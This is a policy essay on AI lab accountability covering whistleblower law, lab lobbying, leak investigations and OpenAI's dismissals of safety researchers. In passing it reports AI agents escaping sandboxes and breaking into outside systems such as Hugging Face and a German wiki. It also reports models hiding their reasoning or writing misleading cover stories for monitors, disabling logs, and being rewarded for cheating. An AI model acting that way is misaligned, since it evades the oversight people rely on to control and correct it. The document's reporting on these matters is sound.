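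OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said on September 28 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Both decisions must have been expensive, but they followed a new failure. California alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run on September 20, and that the run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected the escape. OpenAI might have paused training after the escape even if Altman had promised nothing.

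Anthropic's restraint is harder to see from outside, and its steps to pause some training came before the pledge. In November, Amodei described the company's voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Neither can show outsiders which models Anthropic would have built by now without the pledge.

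On September 29, the day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing (reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The workers said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

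Pusateri said that OpenAI took all such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognized "a need to move faster" on security. He also said it had slowed some development. The newspaper relied on unnamed employees, though its reporters saw messages. It disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

The emails show what the company did when monitoring conflicted with a release date and no outsider knew about the conflict. A promise to slow down would matter most in that situation. The emails predate Altman's pledge, so they don't show that he broke it.

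### Subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit and seeking approval for its restructuring from the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That May its lawyers sent California's attorney general a 13-page letter attacking the plan's critics. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* later made the letter public. After sending the letter, OpenAI used the lawsuit to demand documents from some of those critics.

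NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. They included Encode, the Midas Project, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted to know about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, which Calvin thought was arguably fair. It also wanted his private messages about SB 53, a bill that Encode supported and California's legislators were still debating. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. Both men said Musk didn't fund their groups.

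Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had subpoenaed Encode because the group had filed a brief supporting Musk's case without fully disclosing its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was less comfortable with the subpoenas and wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

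Kwon's argument justifies asking Encode whether Musk was funding it, but it is a poor reason to ask for a lawyer's messages about a bill. It barely applies to the Midas Project, which had filed nothing in the case.

No judge is known to have ruled on whether these requests were proper. Calvin's side objected and withheld the messages, and Kwon later said that the period for gathering evidence had closed. Calvin pointed out that a magistrate judge had criticized how OpenAI sought evidence, but those remarks concerned the wider dispute with Musk. The nonprofits still needed lawyers to deal with the requests, and Johnston said the subpoena had made it hard for his group to get insurance.

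OpenAI isn't the only company to have pressured critics. According to The Information, which didn't name the company, one lab sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative a cease-and-desist letter during its campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Labs also try to influence how much the law will require them to disclose. According to The Information, several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have opposed bills that would protect whistleblowers, on the grounds that trade secrets might get out.

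The clearest early example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans, imposed liability for catastrophes and protected whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI and that a state law would drive talent away. Anthropic asked for substantial changes, including a narrower whistleblower section. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

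The companies split over its milder successor, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025. OpenAI stopped short of opposing it, but asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements, which would have let OpenAI avoid some of the state's requirements. Meta called the law a positive step once Newsom had signed it. In March 2025, Google had told the White House that it wanted federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and warned against "overbroad" disclosure requirements that could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The trade group Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, opposed SB 53.

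Some of the same people and companies have put money into elections:

- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that prefers light national rules. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law requiring labs to publish safety plans and report incidents. The money was the couple's own and didn't come from OpenAI.
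- Meta committed about $65 million to groups of its own that concentrate on state elections.
- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards.

Anthropic gave money to the side that wants more disclosure, but the gift may still have been self-interested, because a company that already publishes a good deal loses less from a law that makes its rivals do the same. The trade secret argument is weaker against whistleblower protection than against mandatory publication, because a law can let an engineer take a document to a regulator without letting anyone post it online.

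### Are the warnings themselves publicity?

Skeptics have long suspected that executives talk about the dangers of AI because it is good for business. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which attracts investors, and a chief executive who worries publicly seems like the right person to be in charge. Frightened legislators may also write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. Amodei acknowledges in his first essay that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (trying to shape the rules for its own benefit).

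The timing of that essay gave them another argument. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed a confidential draft of its listing documents. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto places "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" at one end of the range of reactions, though he himself takes Amodei's worries at face value.

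The warnings do not appear to be only advertising, because people with nothing to sell are worried too. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who runs no frontier lab, argued in September that OpenAI's training may have rewarded its agents for cheating. Amodei says he began working on AI risk by 2016, years before he had a company to promote. The attack on Hugging Face also gave the warnings considerable support.

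The regulatory capture explanation fits some companies better than others. It predicts that labs will lobby for demanding rules, and Anthropic has backed some. OpenAI's executives have issued similar warnings about AI, but the company resisted SB 1047 and sought a way around parts of SB 53. SB 53 also does little to keep small rivals out, because its heaviest duties fall on the largest developers.

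The publicity argument better explains which dangers executives choose to talk about. A warning about superintelligence makes the company that gives it look impressive, while a report that its agents took over an old German wiki doesn't. OpenAI's leaders spoke freely about the future of humanity but kept quiet about the wiki. Even the candid July report, which could have seemed like a boast because the model involved was so impressive, was not posted on the official account.

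A true warning can also be good for business, so the benefit to the company does not show whether the warning is true. It is more useful to ask whether the executive who gives the warning will also publish the test results behind it.

### When fear for reputation helps

A company that cares about its reputation has a reason to behave well. For example, Amodei writes that when a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could give rivals a false idea of what recruits care about.

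There is independent evidence that embarrassment gets AI companies to change their behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both dropped non-disparagement clauses after journalists exposed OpenAI's. Altman matched Amodei's promise about evaluators within hours, when refusing would have looked bad. After security researchers at Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 to demonstrate a flaw, the company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, told them it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologized, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

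Reputation can put pressure on a lab faster than a court can, and in matters that no statute covers. It is also the only pressure on a lab in a country or state with no AI law.

Reputational pressure depends on somebody finding out about a problem. OpenAI wrote its disclosure rules within two weeks of the wiki report, and might not have written them at all if the researchers hadn't pieced the deleted pages back together. Until then, the company's concern for its reputation gave it a reason to say nothing.

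## Whistleblower protection

Employees usually know about an incident like the one on the German wiki long before outside researchers can work out what happened. A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. An employer who punishes someone for certain reports, known as protected disclosures, commits illegal retaliation. But most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worries people inside the labs is legal.

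### The June 2024 letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) 18 days after Vox first reported on OpenAI's exit agreements. They argued that the labs know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervise the labs effectively, staff are among the few people who can hold them to account. Yet confidentiality agreements stop staff from raising concerns outside the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws don't help with risks that are not yet regulated.

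The signatories asked the labs to commit to four principles:

1. The company won't use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach its board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. It will let them raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
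4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last request is the most controversial. The signatories accepted that staff should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists, and should never release confidential information unnecessarily. But they didn't say who decides that a process has failed. If a board properly investigated an engineer's concern and rejected it, the engineer might still believe the process had failed.

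Six of the 13 signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current lab employee to sign by name. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous hotline.

### What the laws protect

The United States has no single whistleblower law. Instead, each law protects certain people who report certain things to certain recipients.

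| Law | In force | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 2002 | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud, including fraud on shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 2010 | Staff of listed and private companies | Suspected securities violations | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay |
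| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Long-standing | All employees | Suspected violations of any law | Government agencies, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| SB 53 | January 2026 | Lab staff responsible for certain safety risks | Catastrophic dangers, violations of the act | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, certain colleagues | Court orders, attorney's fees |
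| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current form since January 2022 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | December 2021, and August 2026 for the AI Act | Workers, former workers, applicants, contractors | Breaches of many EU laws, now including the AI Act | Employers, authorities, sometimes the public | Compensation, and the employer must disprove retaliation |

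Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank are securities laws that concern investors. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of listed companies, so it has applied to Anthropic since its listing but doesn't yet apply to OpenAI. Dodd-Frank also covers private companies, but the Supreme Court decided in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after telling only a manager has no retaliation claim under it.

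SB 53 is the only one of the American laws written for AI labs. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its full protection, as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it, is narrow:

- The employee must be responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include a model escaping control and injuring someone, or deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.
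- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has violated the act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.
- A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count.
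- The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

The permitted recipients of these reports don't include journalists, outside evaluators or the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects the labs' own incident reports. An employee who reported a violation of the act to that office could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports to any government agency.

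SB 53 gives employees who qualify a good chance in court. They need only show that their report contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. This matters because the employer usually controls the evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI denies that the two are connected, and according to the paper she would struggle to prove that they are.

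A judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the employer's action would scare other staff into silence. The lab can't suspend that order by appealing. For someone with unvested shares, the order could be worth more than compensation years later, because the shares could keep vesting if it restored their job. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with requiring notices that tell staff their rights and a secure channel for raising concerns.

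The European law covers far more people. It also protects people who go to the press if they have already reported to the authorities and no one acted in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025, but the Directive's protection didn't extend to such reports until August 2, 2026, so for about eight months people could use the channel without being sure the law would protect them.

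### An employee who doubted the sandbox

Sayidali and colleagues suggest a useful test case. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The agent used two models, one of them an advanced prototype, and OpenAI had intentionally left some safeguards off for the test. Suppose an employee had realized beforehand that the sandbox wouldn't hold, warned a government body, and then lost their job.

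US securities law would probably not protect the employee. The employee would need to connect the weak sandbox to fraud, for example by showing that OpenAI had assured investors that it isolated such tests. Dodd-Frank would also require the employee to report to the SEC, which is not an obvious place to report a faulty sandbox.

California's general whistleblower law covers only suspected violations, and no break-in had yet happened. However, SB 53 requires large labs to follow their own published safety frameworks. If OpenAI's framework promised to isolate dangerous tests, knowingly using a weak sandbox would violate the act. Any employee could then report it under the general law, without having to predict a catastrophe or belong to a safety team. Specific promises therefore extend whistleblower protection, but this also gives labs a reason to write vague ones.

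If the framework made no such promise, the employee would have to rely on SB 53's protection for reports of danger. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack by an escaped model as one kind of incident. But there are no reports that the July break-in injured anyone, so the employee would have to argue that such an escape could foreseeably cause more than $1 billion in damage. That is a reasonable fear when a model can break into well-protected systems, but a judge might disagree. A network engineer who maintained the sandbox might also not count as someone responsible for safety risks.

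New York's law fits the case better than any other American law in force, because it has no minimum number of casualties. But it protects people employed in New York, and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. To be protected, an employee generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless an exception applies, such as an imminent and serious danger. A court could also decide that a break-in at a software company doesn't threaten public "health or safety".

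In Europe, the break-in would have come too early for the AI Act's whistleblower protection, which began shortly afterwards. Protection would still be doubtful in a similar case today. The AI Act exempts the testing of models before release, so a faulty sandbox for a prototype might not breach it, although the Directive also covers EU rules on network security. A researcher in Dublin could at least try to claim protection under these rules, but one in San Francisco dismissed by an American employer would probably get little help from European law.

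The employee might therefore have had protection, but could hardly have known it in advance. Few people would risk a well-paid job on a legal argument that their own lawyer called uncertain.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect employees who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a lab's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Labs themselves should welcome another kind of report the bill would protect, those about security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI.

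The bill covers current and former employees and contractors. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress, or someone at the company with the power to deal with the problem. A reasonable belief would be enough, even if mistaken. The employee who doubted the sandbox would clearly be covered, provided they could show that OpenAI wasn't responding properly to the danger.

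The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees. The case of Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, helped clarify its limits. She told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that staff shortages were making a parkway less safe, and the government later dismissed her. The federal appeals court that heard her case considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Chambers eventually won her job back. By that standard, a warning that the sandbox for the next test has a hole in it should qualify, but a warning that superintelligence may kill everyone is probably too general. The federal bill wouldn't protect an employee who went to a newspaper, as Chambers did.

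An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court, with a jury, if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

Suppose the case of the engineer with $2 million of unvested shares lasts two years, during which half of those shares would have vested. At a salary of $300,000, the engineer has lost $600,000 in wages and $1 million in shares. Double back pay would be $1.2 million if a court counts only wages, but $3.2 million if it also counts the shares. The bill doesn't define back pay, so much of its value at a frontier lab could depend on whether courts include shares.

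The bill has broad support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups backed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee handling it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment improves on the bill by adding contractors, but the bill's 2025 text already covered them.

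In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the bill was still pending in November but doesn't name an objector. On September 16, Senator Rand Paul had blocked a different bill, which would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. That objection applies less to whistleblower protection, which places no requirements on the technology and might help Congress understand it.

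If neither the bill nor the amendment passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, senators will have to introduce the bill again. By then, Democrats will hold the Senate 56 to 44 and the House by a wide margin, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Three of the bill's original sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control shouldn't hurt it, though Grassley will no longer chair the Judiciary Committee.

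A rival House package, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but it would override some state AI laws for at least three years. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites the office of one of the package's authors as saying that it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that included SB 53's whistleblower section, the package could replace lab employees' state protection with a federal one. Whether this left them better protected would depend mainly on whether the federal version covered dangers as well as violations and kept SB 53's temporary court orders.

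### Would reports expose trade secrets?

The labs' objection that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets has some merit. A report about a dangerous training method may have to describe the method, government offices get hacked, and officials sometimes take jobs with a company's competitors. An angry employee could also present a grievance as a safety concern and disclose far more information than the concern required.

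Federal trade secret law already lets employees take secrets to officials when they suspect lawbreaking. If that is acceptable when a lab has broken an employment regulation, it also seems acceptable when a lab is about to run a dangerous test that no regulation forbids, because the same secrets would go to the same officials.

SB 53 also includes some protections for confidential information. It exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and requires the attorney general to "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to another agency. An employee can report a hole in a sandbox without disclosing a model's weights or training recipe. The SEC has received tips about corporate secrets for years, and its whistleblower program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office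 From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026).

The objection is much stronger against the last request in the Right to Warn letter, which would protect people who publish confidential information. A company can't retrieve a secret once it is on the internet, and rivals abroad can read it. European law deals with this by protecting publication only under strict conditions. American legislators could do the same, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects publication.

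The federal bill may not protect employees who reveal trade secrets while reporting a danger that breaks no law. It forbids retaliation for a "lawful act" but doesn't mention trade secrets, and the existing exception to trade secret law covers only reports of suspected legal violations. A lab could therefore argue that such an employee acted unlawfully and deserved no protection. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that extends the exception to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

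### What the labs' own policies add

The Right to Warn letter asked companies for commitments, which can give staff more protection than any law requires. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute still counted OpenAI as the only major AI company that had published its full reporting policy. Anthropic then took similar steps, and OpenAI updated its policy again, which The Information described in its headline as one-upping Anthropic. The news outlet thought this could pressure other labs to follow.

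In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, Anthropic promised that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from publicly raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed. It also promised staff a way to report breaches of the policy anonymously. Meta and xAI had published no comparable promise by January 2026.

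Since January 2026, California law has set a minimum standard for all of these labs. A lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give its safety staff a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. It must send anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports with its directors and officers at least every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. The law partly meets the letter's second request, but it doesn't require labs to give staff a way to report to an independent organization.

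None of the big labs appears to have accepted the fourth request. Their reluctance is understandable, because accepting it would amount to promising in advance not to punish a leak.

Anonymity can also be hard to achieve. If five people know that a model has been switching off its log, a manager who receives an anonymous report about it knows that one of them probably sent it. A hotline wouldn't have helped the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, because their warning had already reached the people in charge. Internal channels work well for problems that managers don't know about, but badly for those they have decided to accept.

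From January 1, 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports received from lab employees under SB 53. This will give the public its first official indication of how many people use the law. A low number would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that labs are fixing problems internally, that few employees qualify, or that staff don't trust the process.

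### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Beri and Baker's March 2026 study offers some evidence about what makes people report. They drew a random sample of 30 cases since 1970 from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, recording 58 items of information from interviews and news reports. The cases dated from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. More than 40 percent concerned governments rather than companies.

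At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and 27 percent a financial one, though few could have expected a reward. The researchers tried not to take the whistleblowers' noble accounts of themselves at face value, so they compared these with other people's accounts and with the whistleblowers' incentives.

Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers experienced retaliation, and between 43 and 57 percent damaged their careers by speaking up. The lower figures assume that none of the unknown cases involved such harm, and the higher figures assume that all of them did. Four people received death threats. Only 13 percent reported anonymously.

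These percentages don't show what an AI researcher should expect. Every case in the sample is famous, and in every one the report eventually succeeded. Journalists are more likely to write about a whistleblower who lost a job than one whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem, so the retaliation figure may be too high. But the people who were most afraid never reported anything, so they don't appear in the sample. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the anonymity figure in particular is probably misleading, because an anonymous whistleblower rarely becomes well known.

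The order in which people reported is more useful because it matches earlier research on less famous cases. Half of the 30 first told someone inside the organization. By their last report, more than 80 percent had gone outside. A law like Dodd-Frank protects people only once they report to the regulator, so many of them are unprotected when they first report. SB 53, New York's law and the federal bill all protect internal reports as well.

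Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay rewards, as the SEC does when it gives tipsters 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanction. The federal bill offers none. Such rewards depend on the size of the fine, and SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even 30 percent of that is $300,000, less than the $400,000 that the engineer with the logging fault could expect to lose by speaking out at a listed lab. European fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, which would allow much larger rewards, but the EU doesn't offer any.

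## Leaks, leak investigations and disputed dismissals

Staff who have given up on internal channels sometimes talk to journalists, usually anonymously, because their contracts forbid it and neither SB 53 nor the pending federal bill protects people who go to the press. Much of what outsiders know about the labs comes from these leaks. Journalists relied on them to report OpenAI's threat to cancel vested equity, Astra's looped layers, the emails warning executives about weak monitoring, and Google DeepMind's embargo on research papers, none of which the companies had announced.

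### Why leaks are hard to weigh

Leaked documents are the easiest leaks to check. When Vox published OpenAI's exit papers, readers could see the wording and the signatures. But most leaks are accounts from anonymous sources, so readers have to trust the journalist's judgment of those sources.

The November 2026 Axios report on staff fears relies mainly on accounts like these. According to Mills, sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

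More than two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same account, and OpenAI had already admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. But Mills doesn't say how many sources worked at each company, and some worked at neither. Readers also can't tell which company's models wrote the cover stories, how often, or in what kind of test. International Business Times UK pointed out that the article included no response from executives to the charge about profits. The most concrete detail in either company's reply was Anthropic's statement that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, which outsiders can't check.

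Even an honest source sees only part of a company. Someone who tests models for deception all day will see a lot of deception, and may not know what executives have decided to do about it. Sources can also have mixed motives. A researcher whose project lost computing power to another team may describe the decision as reckless, and an employee about to join a rival may enjoy embarrassing the company they are leaving. Companies benefit from anonymous sources too, as when a person briefed on OpenAI's internal discussions told reporters that staff had kept their shares out of confidence in the company. A self-interested source can still be right, but readers can't allow for a source's interests if they don't know who the source is.

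Leaks also make companies hard to compare. The Axios story covered Anthropic and OpenAI, but unreleased models at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI may be no easier to control. Staff at those three companies may have talked less to Axios.

Some leaks also do damage. Rivals learned from The Information's story about Astra, for example, that OpenAI had found looped layers worth using. A lab has a legitimate reason to look for the source of such a leak, but the search can end the careers of people who say they leaked nothing.

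### How OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers

Most of what the public knows about the sequence of events comes from Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation that includes both sides' accounts.

Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led the 2025 paper on monitoring, whose co-authors included Jasmine Wang and Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Balesni and Korbak later joined OpenAI, where Wang managed programs for the safety team.

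In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that labs avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing down the steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

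Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyze the logs, and Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

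The Information published its story about Astra on September 1. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating the leak. Its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with the outside researcher to delete automatically.

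California generally bars employers from asking to see their staff's personal messages. It makes an exception when an employer reasonably believes the messages are relevant to an investigation of misconduct and uses them only for that investigation. A leak inquiry probably fits the exception, although someone whose job is at stake may not feel free to refuse the request.

A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. The researchers then wrote a four-page letter to board members and OpenAI's safety committees, and published it on October 8. Mowshowitz quotes its three main requests:

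1. OpenAI should keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it.
2. It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
3. It should support open discussion between its safety researchers and the rest of the field.

The letter also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations. An OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. On October 9, OpenAI wrote on X that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. It added that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust", according to Associated Press (2026).

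### What the two sides agree on

The table compares the two accounts on each disputed point.

| Point | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason | They mishandled sensitive information, in a pattern of misconduct with several violations | Balesni believes they put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Whether secrets got out | They handled information outside established procedures | They never shared confidential information with anyone outside |
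| Korbak's contact with METR | It hasn't linked the dismissals to METR | Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the way he communicated with METR was the reason |
| Signal | It hadn't approved the app, but its use wasn't the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
| Wang and an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself | Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access, which she had asked it to remove almost a year earlier |

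Wang says she opened one sensitive email by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody else what it contained. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI had originally given Wang the access for recruiting.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that it examined the phones, or that some of the researchers used Signal. Both sides also accept that Korbak's job included working with METR. They disagree about what he was allowed to tell METR, and how.

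OpenAI hasn't disclosed which information the three mishandled, who received it, or which rules they broke. The researchers say they didn't get a written explanation. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it identified The Information's source or what happened to the other people it questioned. Greenblatt denies giving reporters any confidential information.

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. A detailed accusation could lead to a defamation suit, and describing a secret could reveal it. Mowshowitz, who is generally sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that legal and ethical limits might prevent a fuller account. But these limits don't explain why the researchers themselves have no written account. OpenAI could send each of them a letter that names the policy and the violation without repeating the secret, and let them decide whether to publish the letter.

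### Three other disputed dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. The technology news site Silicon UK reported that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling future superintelligent systems.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarizes an interview in which Aschenbrenner later gave his own account. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to better protect its weights and algorithms from spies, especially Chinese ones. By his account, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so. He also said that before his dismissal, investigators questioned him about his views on safety and his team's "loyalty" to the company.

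OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a document of rough ideas with outside researchers six months earlier. But *OpenAI #8* quotes him as saying the company told him it was dismissing him, and not just warning him, "because of the security memo". Mowshowitz had seen no denial when he wrote the post in June 2024. The following month, OpenAI told The New York Times that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure.

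In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called false. Unlike in the other disputes, OpenAI didn't accuse her of mishandling information.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has sued xAI and SpaceX. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers on June 9, gives a detailed but one-sided history. Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees, and by December he led a team and reported to the co-founder Jimmy Ba. He says he repeatedly warned that xAI's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that it treated racial groups differently. He alleges Ba replied that "AI safety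 is useless".

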